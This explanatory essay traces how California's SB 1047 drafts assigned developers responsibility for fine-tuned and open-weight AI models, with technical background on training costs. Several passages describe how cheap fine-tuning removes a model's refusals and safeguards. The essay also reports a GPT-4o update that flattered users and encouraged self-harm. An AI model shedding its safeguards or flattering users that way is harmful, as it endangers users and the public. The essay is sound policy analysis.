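# Who answers for a fine-tuned AI model: developer responsibility from California's SB 1047 to SB 53

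## What a developer can still control after a model is released or opened to fine-tuning

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The California bill would have required companies that train the largest AI models to test them and take precautions against catastrophe. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024) lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, and automated crime as examples. The state Assembly passed the final text on 28 August 2024 and the Senate passed it the next day, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A narrower statute, SB 53, followed in 2025.

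Much of the argument over the bill concerned copies of models. Some AI companies keep their models on their own computers and let customers send questions to them. Others publish their models, so anyone can download them, change them and run the changed versions. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, but the developer's duty to take reasonable care (the ordinary negligence standard, based on what a prudent person would do) also covered modified copies outside its control. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability only for models that companies "directly control", omitting the duty for copies outside their control, which open-source developers objected to most.

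A stranger might download a model, retrain it for a day, and use the result in an attack that kills hundreds of people. How far the company that originally trained the model should have to answer for the attack depends partly on the technical question of what it could have seen or stopped.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) prints the first few weights of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion of them: 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012, −0.0016. The program that uses the weights is fewer than 300 lines long. It turns the words of a prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, and produces numbers that represent the next word. Anyone who has the weights and the program has the whole model, and with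 suitable hardware can run it without any connection to the company that made it.

Training sets a model's weights, which start as random numbers. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual word, and shifts the weights slightly to make the next prediction closer. It repeats this over trillions of words. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from the weights of a finished model and continues on new data, usually a small collection of examples of the desired behaviour.

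Fine-tuning is cheap because the expensive part, the original training, is already done. In 2024 Nous Research, a company with no control over Meta's work, made Hermes 3 by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone can download). Microsoft Azure's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for the original training of the 405B model. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the specialised processors that AI companies use. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) gives 2,086 GPU-hours for fine-tuning on about 390 million tokens (words or parts of words), which is about sixteen hours on 128 processors. That is about one fifteen-thousandth of the GPU-hours Meta used. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the price that *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, uses for its own costs, Meta's run would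 have cost around $62 million and the Nous Research run around $4,200.

Those figures slightly understate the effort of fine-tuning, because the 2,086 hours cover only the final run, not the trial runs or the work of assembling the data. But other estimates are similar. *Understanding the Performance and Estimating the Cost of LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) estimates that the cheapest way of tuning Mixtral, a smaller model, on a dataset of more than two million queries would cost $3,460. In Howard's example, outsiders retrained the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B to answer political questions freely, using about 0.03% of the original training time.

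Howard also wrote that more than 99% of the computation in training goes into the base model, the general-purpose predictor that comes before any fine-tuning. That claim is now somewhat out of date. The Olmo 3 team found that the later stages, and the repeated testing they require, now take a "non-trivial share" of the hours. This narrows the gap in computation between base training and later stages for a developer finishing its own model, but much less for an outsider who wants to change one behaviour and can take everything else as given.

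For a few thousand dollars, a downstream modifier (anyone other than the original developer who changes a model) got most of the ability that Meta had paid tens of millions for. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the modified model, Hermes 3, scored 85.0 and Meta's own chat version scored 86.1. The gap was wider on a harder version of the test, 54.1 against 63.5. Hermes 3 also had a different policy on what to refuse, because Teknium and colleagues had taken refusals out of their training data. They hold that guardrails belong in the surrounding system and that the model itself should simply follow instructions.

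### Why legislators count operations and dollars

SB 1047 applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Llama 3.1 405B, the biggest downloadable model of summer 2024, was well under the operations threshold. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Meta used 3.8×10^25 operations to train the model on 16.55 trillion tokens. That is close to the 4×10^25 given by a rule of thumb of about six operations per weight per token, since the model has 405 billion weights. The training took more than 54 days on up to 16,384 processors. At the same pace, 10^26 operations would have taken nearly five months.

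SB 1047 used the amount of computing in a training run as a threshold partly because a developer knows it in advance. Several of the bill's duties began before training, when there was no model to test and the size of the planned run was one of the few facts available. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, so the amount of computing is a rough proxy for capability. The bill also set a dollar threshold, and a run had to meet both. As computing gets cheaper, a small laboratory will one day be able to afford a run of 10^26 operations, but the rule would not cover that run once its cost fell below the dollar limit. The bill calculated cost at average market rates for rented computing, so a company with its own data centres could not report a lower cost than a company that rents.

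Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to this whole approach, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Counting operations is a good way to find companies that carry out enormous training runs, but it mostly misses people who fine-tune the models afterwards, even when they change the models' behaviour a lot. By the same rule of thumb, and counting the four passes that Nous Research made over its data, fine-tuning Hermes 3 took roughly 4×10^21 operations, which is less than a twenty-thousandth of 10^26 and thousands of times below the bill's separate threshold for fine-tuning.

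### What control survives in three arrangements

The *STPA Handbook*, a hazard analysis manual by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, defines a controller as whoever or whatever makes decisions about a process. A control action is a command the controller uses to affect that process, and feedback is the information that comes back. A controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation, according to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies the method to AI. Here the controller is the original developer, meaning the company that did the initial training, and the process is the model in use, including all its copies.

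| The developer can still… | Model served only from the developer's computers | Fine-tuning service on the developer's computers | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Prompts, answers and patterns of use | The same, plus the customer's training data and tests of the tuned version | Indirect signs, such as modified versions that people post publicly |
| Change | The model and its safeguards, for all users at once | The safeguards around every tuned version | Future releases, which users may ignore |
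| Stop | Any account, or the whole service | A training job, a tuned version before launch, or any account | Only the copies it runs itself |
| Withdraw | The model | Tuned versions as well as the original | Its own download page, while existing copies stay in use |

The three columns are points on a longer scale. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a scale that runs from systems that never leave the company to the release of weights, data and code together. But most of the argument about SB 1047 fits into the three columns.

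A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). OpenAI used several of these controls at once in April 2025, after outside testers found that an updated version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI restored the previous version. These controls still have gaps, because a provider can read the questions and answers but often knows little about what the customer does with them.

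A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's weights without holding them. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, and OpenAI runs the training and then tests the resulting model in 13 categories of harmful content. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from use. Microsoft also screens the training data before the job runs and rejects it if it contains harmful content above a set severity. A host can therefore check and block both the training data and the resulting model, which a developer cannot do when others fine-tune weights it has published.

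How much protection this gives is less certain. OpenAI's 13 categories cover ordinary content moderation, such as hate, violence, sexual material and self-harm. One category, "illicit", covers advice on committing illegal acts, but biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, the harms SB 1047 addressed, have no category of their own. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, acknowledges that customers can also use fine-tuning services to override a hosted model's guardrails. Unlike a developer that has released its weights, a host that discovers this later can still close the account and switch off the model.

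OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, although it gives no safety reason. According to *Deprecations*, its public list of retirements, OpenAI bars new customers from May 2026 and ends new training jobs for everyone on 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, and it set 23 October 2026 as the date for removing several of these versions, including those built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The customers who made them had no copies. Customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms, according to the software vendor Tessl (2026).

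Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer ensure that a fault is fixed in every copy. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of a model named gpt-oss-120b, which according to Casper and colleagues now has more than three million downloads a month from a single site. Had testers found a fault in it like the one in GPT-4o, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but could not have made them do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that, for open-weight models in general, no one can roll back all the existing copies and a developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Taking down the download page only affects people who have not yet downloaded the model, and even they may find it elsewhere.

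Publishing the weights is the developer's last control action over any given copy. The developer may still get some feedback. Researchers have found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and a developer can search public sites for altered versions of its own model or try to trace them by hidden markings, though Tse and colleagues warn that such markings are harder to sustain once other people hold the weights. The *STPA Handbook* says a diagram of control can expose flaws such as feedback reaching someone with "no ability to do anything about it". A developer is in that position when it finds a dangerous version of its model on a stranger's server.

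The price and scarcity of hardware hold modifiers back, but the developer controls neither. Teknium and colleagues needed at least seven machines, each with eight high-end processors, to fine-tune the 405-billion-weight model. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-equipped groups. But they add that one such group can strip out the safeguards and post the modified model for ordinary users to download.

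The developer keeps control of everything that comes before publication, including the choice of training data, the tests, and the decision whether to publish and to whom. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let selected security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. It could have stopped at any point before that. Tse and colleagues also want developers to judge a model, before release, by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get it to do through fine-tuning, because its behaviour on the day of release is a poor guide to how copies will behave a month later.

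## The drafts of February to June 2024: from exempt derivatives to a computing threshold

From its first version, SB 1047 required developers to judge a model partly by what other people could turn it into. *Bill Texts*, a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists twelve versions of the bill, eight dated between 7 February and 20 June 2024. The February version required the original developer to consider every later version of its model, however much training somebody else had added. The 5 June version added a cut-off at 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original model. On 20 June a committee replaced that percentage with a fixed number of operations, though it already doubted that the new number would work.

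### Who was exempt in February

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform about as well. It had no dollar threshold. Most duties fell only on the developer of a covered model "that is not a derivative model". A derivative model was a modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a model combined with other software. The definition excluded only "an entirely independently trained artificial intelligence model".

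A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model therefore had almost no duties under the bill. It did not have to test the result, write a safety plan or certify anything to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created.

The original developer got no such relief. Unless it had already shown its model to be safe, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release to prevent anyone from using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from weapons such as biological weapons, certain kinds of damage totalling $500 million, and comparably grave harms. The developer also had to set "reasonable requirements" for anyone building derivatives. It could not release the original model, or even begin training it, if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could cause a critical harm with a derivative.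 Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

The exemption in effect made the company that trained the original model responsible for modified versions. That is fairly sensible for a case like Hermes 3, which owed nearly all its ability to Meta's original training. It makes much less sense when a second company downloads a published model and trains it further with ten times the computing power of the original run, since most of the resulting model's ability probably comes from that second company. Under the February wording, the result would still have been a derivative, because nobody had trained it entirely independently. The original developer would have had to guard against whatever the second company made, even though the second company was almost exempt.

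### Capabilities that appear only after fine-tuning

The original developer had to look for a "hazardous capability". A covered model had one if people could use the model to enable a critical harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to a covered model. The capability counted even if it would appear only after fine-tuning and other modifications "performed by third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities".

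For example, a newly finished model might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer brings in outside specialists, who fine-tune the refusals away and add some technical data, and the modified model then produces a working procedure. Under this rule, the original model has a hazardous capability even though it refused every request.

The mention of experts limited the rule somewhat, because it described a test that a developer could arrange rather than requiring a prediction of everything a stranger might try. Other parts of the bill were broader, requiring the developer to allow for "the possibility of posttraining modifications" without mentioning experts. The bill's definition of such modifications included further training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software.

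Some rule of this kind was hard to avoid once the bill exempted derivatives. The bill did not require downstream modifiers to test their models, so the original developer's assessment was the only required check on what modified versions could do. If that assessment had covered only the model's behaviour as shipped, a developer could have trained a very capable model, taught it to refuse dangerous requests and declared it safe, even though an outsider could cheaply undo the refusals.

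### The safety determination and the limited duty exemption

Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". Such a determination meant the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and later modification.

Because a planned model cannot be tested, the bill let the developer compare it with other models. The developer could make the determination if the planned model would score lower, on all the relevant benchmarks, than either a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or another model that already had a determination. Once the developer certified its reasons under penalty of perjury, most of the other duties no longer applied.

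A company at the frontier could rarely use this route, since it usually trains a new model to beat the existing ones. It could still train the model without the determination, but it first had to secure the weights against theft, build a way to shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe tests that included fine-tuning by outside experts. The developer ran those tests after training and could make the determination then if the results were good enough. Otherwise, it could release the model only with safeguards and only if no unreasonable risk remained.

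The February text also limited how much a developer had to foresee. A determination was unreasonable if it ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk, and a risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the federal AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Division, or a testing or standards body that either of these offices cited. So a developer could not ignore the problem if another developer had shown that a few hours of fine-tuning removed the safeguards from a comparable model, but a method invented a year after release would not have made the determination unreasonable.

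The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed the bill. In early April, the day after the Senate Judiciary Committee passed it, CalChamber (2024) called its requirements, including the determination before training, "confusing and infeasible". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, includes the Chamber's later argument that developers were left in a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to train a model in order to test it but could not train it until they had made the determination.

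That was a misreading, because a developer that could not make the determination could still train if it took the precautions and saw no unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Chamber's complaint that the procedure was confusing was better supported, since the procedure began with a question that the developers of the most advanced models could not yet answer.

The Senate's amendments softened the procedure but did not change the definition of a derivative. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the version of 20 March, describes a new protection for developers that made the determination wrongly but in good faith. They still complied with the law if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they met the other requirements. By 8 April the California Legislature had also tightened the comparison between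 models. Lower benchmark scores were no longer enough, and the planned model also could not have greater general capability than the model it was compared with.

The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) made the determination optional by changing "shall" to "may", and renamed it the "limited duty exemption". The new name was more accurate, since the procedure had always exempted developers from other duties. This version also expanded the tests by requiring developers to consider whether someone could use the model itself to modify models, or to create another covered model, in a way that produced hazardous capabilities.

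On 5 June the standard also changed. The developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that there was no hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. The bill added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

### The 25 percent rule

The amendments of 5 June also set the first limit on how much outside training a derivative could contain. A model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the number of computing operations used to train the original.

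In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that the June amendments as a whole had damaged the bill, mainly by adding the $100 million threshold. But he called the new computing threshold for fine-tuning "The Big Fix". He reasoned that a developer whose model needed only a little further training had done most of the work and should bear the consequences, whereas someone who added more than a quarter of the original computing had made their own model. He did not insist on the exact percentage.

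Dividing responsibility by the amount of computing works well when a company adds ten times the original amount, but less well when a small change matters a great deal. If a modifier only removes a model's refusals, the dangerous knowledge was already in the original model, and it is reasonable to expect its developer to have considered that risk. But if a modifier adds a small, specialised dataset on weapons, the danger may come from the modifier, yet the original developer is still responsible because the added computing is tiny.

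The rule also had practical problems. A modifier could not calculate 25 percent of the original model's operation count without knowing that count, and companies do not always publish it. The bill therefore required developers who let others fine-tune their models to supply enough information for the calculation. As Mowshowitz noted, this meant they would have to disclose their operation counts.

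The drafting also left a gap. A model that passed the 25 percent mark was no longer a derivative, but the bill did not state that it became a new covered model. The definition of a covered model also did not specify whether the original developer's operations counted towards a modifier's total. If they did not, a company that added 30 percent to a model of 10^26 operations would have fallen well short of the threshold. The original developer would no longer have been responsible for the result, and the modifier might not have been either.

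### The fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations

After the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, it went to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The committee proposed replacing the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations. A copy fine-tuned with less computing than that would be a "covered model derivative", the bill's new name for a derivative model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much would produce a new covered model and become its developer, which closed the gap in the 5 June text. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, the committee approved the bill 8–0 on 18 June and the amended text followed on 20 June. In August the legislature added a $10 million floor to the fine-tuning threshold.

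The effect of the change depends on the size of the original model.

| Operations used to train the original | Most outside fine-tuning a derivative could contain under the 25 percent rule | Fixed threshold | Fixed threshold as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 30% |
| 1.2×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 25% |
| 10^27 | 2.5×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 3% |

For the smallest covered models, the two rules give similar results, though the fixed number leaves the original developer responsible for slightly more. For models above 1.2×10^26 operations, the modifier becomes responsible sooner under the fixed number. With a model trained on 10^27 operations, the 25 percent rule would have let an outsider add 2.5×10^26 operations, more than enough to train a covered model from scratch, and still hold an almost exempt derivative. The committee did not explain why it preferred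 a fixed number, but avoiding that result would have been a good reason. Under a fixed number, the modifier also doesn't need to know exactly how much computing went into the original, and the committee struck out the duty to supply that information.

Either way, the threshold was far above the computing used in ordinary fine-tuning. Mowshowitz cites rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost between $70 million and $110 million in 2024, depending on the processors. At those prices, 3×10^25 operations would have cost between $21 million and $33 million. The Hermes 3 run cost only a few thousand dollars. In practice, the original developer remained responsible for nearly every modified version anyone was likely to make.

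### The committee's doubts about its own number

The committee observed that fine-tuning takes much less computing than initial training, so a threshold of 3×10^25 made the original developer responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of a model after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computing. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote.

The committee cited leaked specifications, which it thought roughly right but possibly unreliable, according to which OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's statement to customers that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. Assuming about 2,048 tokens per example, the committee arrived at roughly 200,000 tokens. Nearly a third of 13 trillion is about 4 trillion, so on these numbers the original developer would have had to answer for fine-tuning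 some twenty million times larger than the amount that begins to change a model's behaviour.

The comparison proves less than it seems to. A hundred examples can change a model's behaviour by teaching it a particular tone or format, without bringing it closer to helping with a weapon. The committee had no figure for how much fine-tuning turns a safe model into a dangerous one, and said only that this might become clearer with time. "Guaranteeing" was also too strong, since the bill asked for reasonable assurance and expressly did not ask for certainty. The fraction of nearly a third is right only for the smallest covered models, and falls to 3 percent for an original model trained with 10^27 operations.

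Still, choosing a better number would not remove the difficulty. A high threshold is hard on original developers, because they have to answer for work that may cost another company tens of millions of dollars and that uses data they never see. A threshold near the point where a model's behaviour starts to change would free them of responsibility for almost every modified model, including one modified only to remove its safeguards. That would have made it pointless to cover modified models at all.

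The committee was unsure of the fine-tuning threshold, so it let a regulator revise it. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could change the threshold by regulation, and it would stay at 3×10^25 operations unless the Division acted. The Division could also change the main threshold of 10^26 operations, about which the committee was equally unsure. The most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of that amount. The committee thought that a model of 10^25 operations might one day be capable of causing a critical harm, and also that models of 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. Any new threshold had to reflect technical developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and had to pick out the models that posed the greatest risk. Only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

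### The copy-and-paste loophole

The committee found another fault in the definition of a derivative. An unmodified copy of a model counted as one, even if the original developer owned the copy. A developer could therefore train a covered model, copy it unchanged to other machines, and claim that the copy was exempt. A court might well have rejected that claim, because the bill was to be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The committee closed the loophole anyway by rewriting the duties to apply to "covered models and covered model derivatives" and making developers responsible for both.

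This went well beyond the original problem. The term "covered model derivative" now included both a developer's own copy on a second set of machines and a stranger's fine-tuned version on a rented server, and the main precautions before release applied to both. The developer's protocol had to identify tests that would provide reasonable assurance that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to use reasonable safeguards to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative.

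The committee also tightened the rule on release. Under earlier drafts, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model if they saw an unreasonable risk. The committee looked the word up in a dictionary and concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to try their best not to release such a model. It replaced this wording with a ban on making a covered model available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could cause or enable a critical harm.

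Other duties applied only to derivatives the developer controlled. The developer had to protect these derivatives against unauthorised access and unsafe modification, report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours, and file annual certifications while they or the covered model remained in use. The committee also dropped the duty to set requirements for people who built derivatives.

In the same round of amendments, the committee abolished the limited duty exemption. It accepted the Chamber's complaint about having to assess a model before training. It also objected that the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. The new text required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol and assess the risks.

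The new draft also dropped the term "hazardous capability" and the clause about fine-tuning by outside experts. Developers still had to describe how their tests assessed the risks of post-training modification, and they now had to examine the danger posed by derivatives directly, instead of treating it as a hidden capability of the original model. But the new definition of critical harm excluded harm caused by information a model produced if that information was "otherwise publicly accessible". If someone fine-tuned a model on public chemical weapons manuals and it repeated their contents, the resulting harm might not have counted. The committee called this exclusion imperfect, and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

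### Full shutdown

Developers of covered models also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In the February text this meant stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody, control or possession "of a person", but the bill did not specify which person. The Senate Judiciary Committee called the requirement a "kill switch", and the Assembly committee described it as a source of "constant consternation for the open-source community".

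If "a person" meant anybody, a developer had to be able to stop copies running on strangers' computers, and so could not have released an open-weight covered model until the model qualified for the safety determination. Mowshowitz had always understood the provision as applying only to copies in the developer's possession, but the wording was ambiguous.

The amendments of 5 June replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. They also added an exception for models received under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor negotiated separately. These conditions describe a standard public licence, the kind that anyone can accept by downloading a model.

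The Chamber argued that publishing models openly would become harder because developers would still have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. It called the new exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and "altogether insufficient". It was right about the difficulty, at least for the licence exception, which takes several readings to understand.

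The Assembly committee replaced the whole definition with three things a developer had to be able to stop: the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". It explained that developers could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than into the model itself. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because the models it downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

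The June list was still slightly ambiguous because "controlled by a developer" followed only the mention of derivatives. The new definition counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the list probably already excluded copies that strangers had downloaded. The California Legislature removed the ambiguity in the final text by adding the same words after "a covered model".

This settled the dispute over shutdown in favour of the open-source developers, but partly defeated the rule's purpose. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody would then be able to shut down a model that anyone could copy. Operators of large computing clusters did have to be able to cut off customers, but only those who used enough computing to train a covered model. A person running a dangerous fine-tuned copy on a few rented machines would have used far less.

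The Chamber separately argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, not with a developer who could neither foresee nor block every use of its model. Narrowing the shutdown rule did not address this objection, because a developer still could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone else's modified version would cause or enable a critical harm.

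## The final text of August 2024, clause by clause

In August 2024 the legislature relaxed several of SB 1047's requirements, but the original developer still had to take precautions against what other people might make from its model. The legislature did not accept the Chamber's argument that only the user who intends a harm should answer for it. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by a senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the changes. Many of them came from the AI company Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists two amended versions that month, dated 19 and 22 August. The enrolled text, the version that both chambers passed and sent to the governor, followed.

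### The August amendments

Someone who fine-tuned another developer's model became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and, under a new cost floor, those operations cost more than $10 million at average market prices for rented computing. The June text had let the Frontier Model Division change the operations threshold starting in 2027, and some critics feared that the Division would set it low enough to bring ordinary fine-tuning under the law. The August text removed the Division and gave this power to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, whose regulations needed the approval of a nine-member board with one seat for the open-source community. The agency could change the operations thresholds but not the dollar amounts, so fine-tuning below the $10 million floor would, in Calvin's words, "never produce obligations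 under the bill".

The floor protected downstream modifiers, not original developers. A modifier who spent $9 million did not become a developer, but the bill was still meant to treat the result as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer's duties extended to it. Raising the floor could only increase the number of modified versions the original developer had to consider.

Another amendment dealt with models that several people fine-tune in turn. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. Calvin explained that nobody would have duties under the bill unless their own fine-tuning passed the whole threshold. If one company added 2×10^25 operations and a second then added the same amount, neither would be a developer, although the total would be 4×10^25. Calvin and Mowshowitz both expected courts to recognize the evasion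 if companies split a run on purpose. The bill did not settle whether a model was still a derivative of the original after two companies had modified it in good faith, one after the other.

The legislature also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", so the standard applied to how a developer behaved rather than how confident it was about its model and the derivatives. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, the change probably meant less rigour about safety but more certainty about the law, because courts have applied the reasonable care standard for hundreds of years.

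This made a considerable difference for modified models, because a developer can give little assurance about a version that a stranger has not made yet, but it can show which modifications it tried, which safeguards it tested and why it decided to publish. The bill listed four factors for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. None of these was conclusive. For example, if a developer of open-weight models had argued that its rivals' safeguards were just as easy to remove, a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

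The final text changed "caused or enabled" to "caused or materially enabled" in the definition of critical harm and in most of the duties. The bill did not define "materially", which Mowshowitz took to mean a significant contribution. The clause on testing still referred to "causing or enabling" a critical harm, but this probably made little difference, since the definition of critical harm already contained "materially".

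### Which duties stopped at the developer's own copies

The California Legislature used the phrase "controlled by the developer", or a close variant, in some clauses of the enrolled text and left it out of others. For the following duties, the only derivatives that counted were those the developer controlled:

- protecting the model and these derivatives against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification
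- being able to shut them down
- appointing senior staff to make sure that employees and contractors working on them followed the safety protocol
- sending the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance while they remained in use
- reporting safety incidents that affected them within 72 hours

Other duties covered derivatives without any such limit:

- writing a safety protocol with tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, and a detailed account of how the tests dealt with post-training modification
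- taking reasonable care, before release, to put safeguards in place against critical harm from the model and its derivatives
- taking reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace a derivative's actions and the resulting harm to that derivative
- not releasing a model or derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm

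The split roughly follows what a developer can do. A company usually needs access to the machines running a model to shut it down, keep intruders out or learn of an incident quickly. It does not need that access to fine-tune its own model before release, find out how dangerous the result is, and decide not to publish. Attribution is harder to classify, because hidden markings may not survive modification.

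A developer's lawyers could have made two arguments for narrowing the duties that had no limit, but neither was strong. First, the safety protocol had to describe how the developer would avoid "producing" a risky model or derivative, and a company could argue that it does not produce what a stranger makes by fine-tuning. The clause on safeguards, however, required reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, whoever had produced them. Second, the lawyers could have read the ban on release as applying only when the released model was itself dangerous. But if a criminal can easily turn a published model into something dangerous, the published model may itself have materially enabled the harm.

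Whether a developer had to file an annual statement depended on the original model and the derivatives the developer controlled, but the statement had to assess the critical harms that derivatives in general might reasonably cause.

### Why readers disagreed about small fine-tunes

According to Mowshowitz, the original developer was responsible for any version fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, likewise wrote that the responsibility would "rest on the original model". *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, a post in the newsletter Accountable AI, concluded instead that Meta would be responsible for a future Llama model that met the thresholds, "but not for versions run by others".

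Both sides were partly right. The Accountable AI post relied on the shutdown rule and quoted wording about computers in the developer's "custody, control, or possession" that is not in the enrolled text. Its conclusion is correct for shutdown, cybersecurity, staff compliance, annual statements and incident reports. It is wrong for testing, safeguards, attribution and the decision to release, the duties open-source developers had most reason to worry about.

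Mowshowitz's summary is closer to the text, but it needs a qualification he gives elsewhere in the guide. The original developer was responsible for its own lack of care, not for everything a modified version did.

Suppose a criminal group downloads a covered model, spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning away its refusals, and uses it in a cyberattack on a water system that kills hundreds of people. The Attorney General could have asked whether the original developer had tested what its model would do without the refusals, and whether publishing the weights was reasonable given the results, but could not have blamed the developer for failing to switch off the group's copy or secure the group's server. Never having run such a test would have left the developer in a weak position. A developer would have had a good defence if it had tested seriously and found that the modified model gave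 little help with such attacks, even though that finding turned out to be wrong.

Brookings accepted that the bill would still make it harder to publish weights if a jury found that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities without restriction was careless. It thought this possible because determined people could remove the safeguards from the leading open-weight models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It also pointed out that ordinary negligence law might lead to the same result without SB 1047, in which case the bill would have changed little.

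### Harms the developer did not enable

Under an exclusion the legislature added in August, a harm counted as a critical harm only if the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a covered model or derivative had caused or materially enabled it. Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. If that person could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch, and the developer's model was no help, the developer has not enabled the harm. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explanation of the bill, adds that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the harm would not have happened without it.

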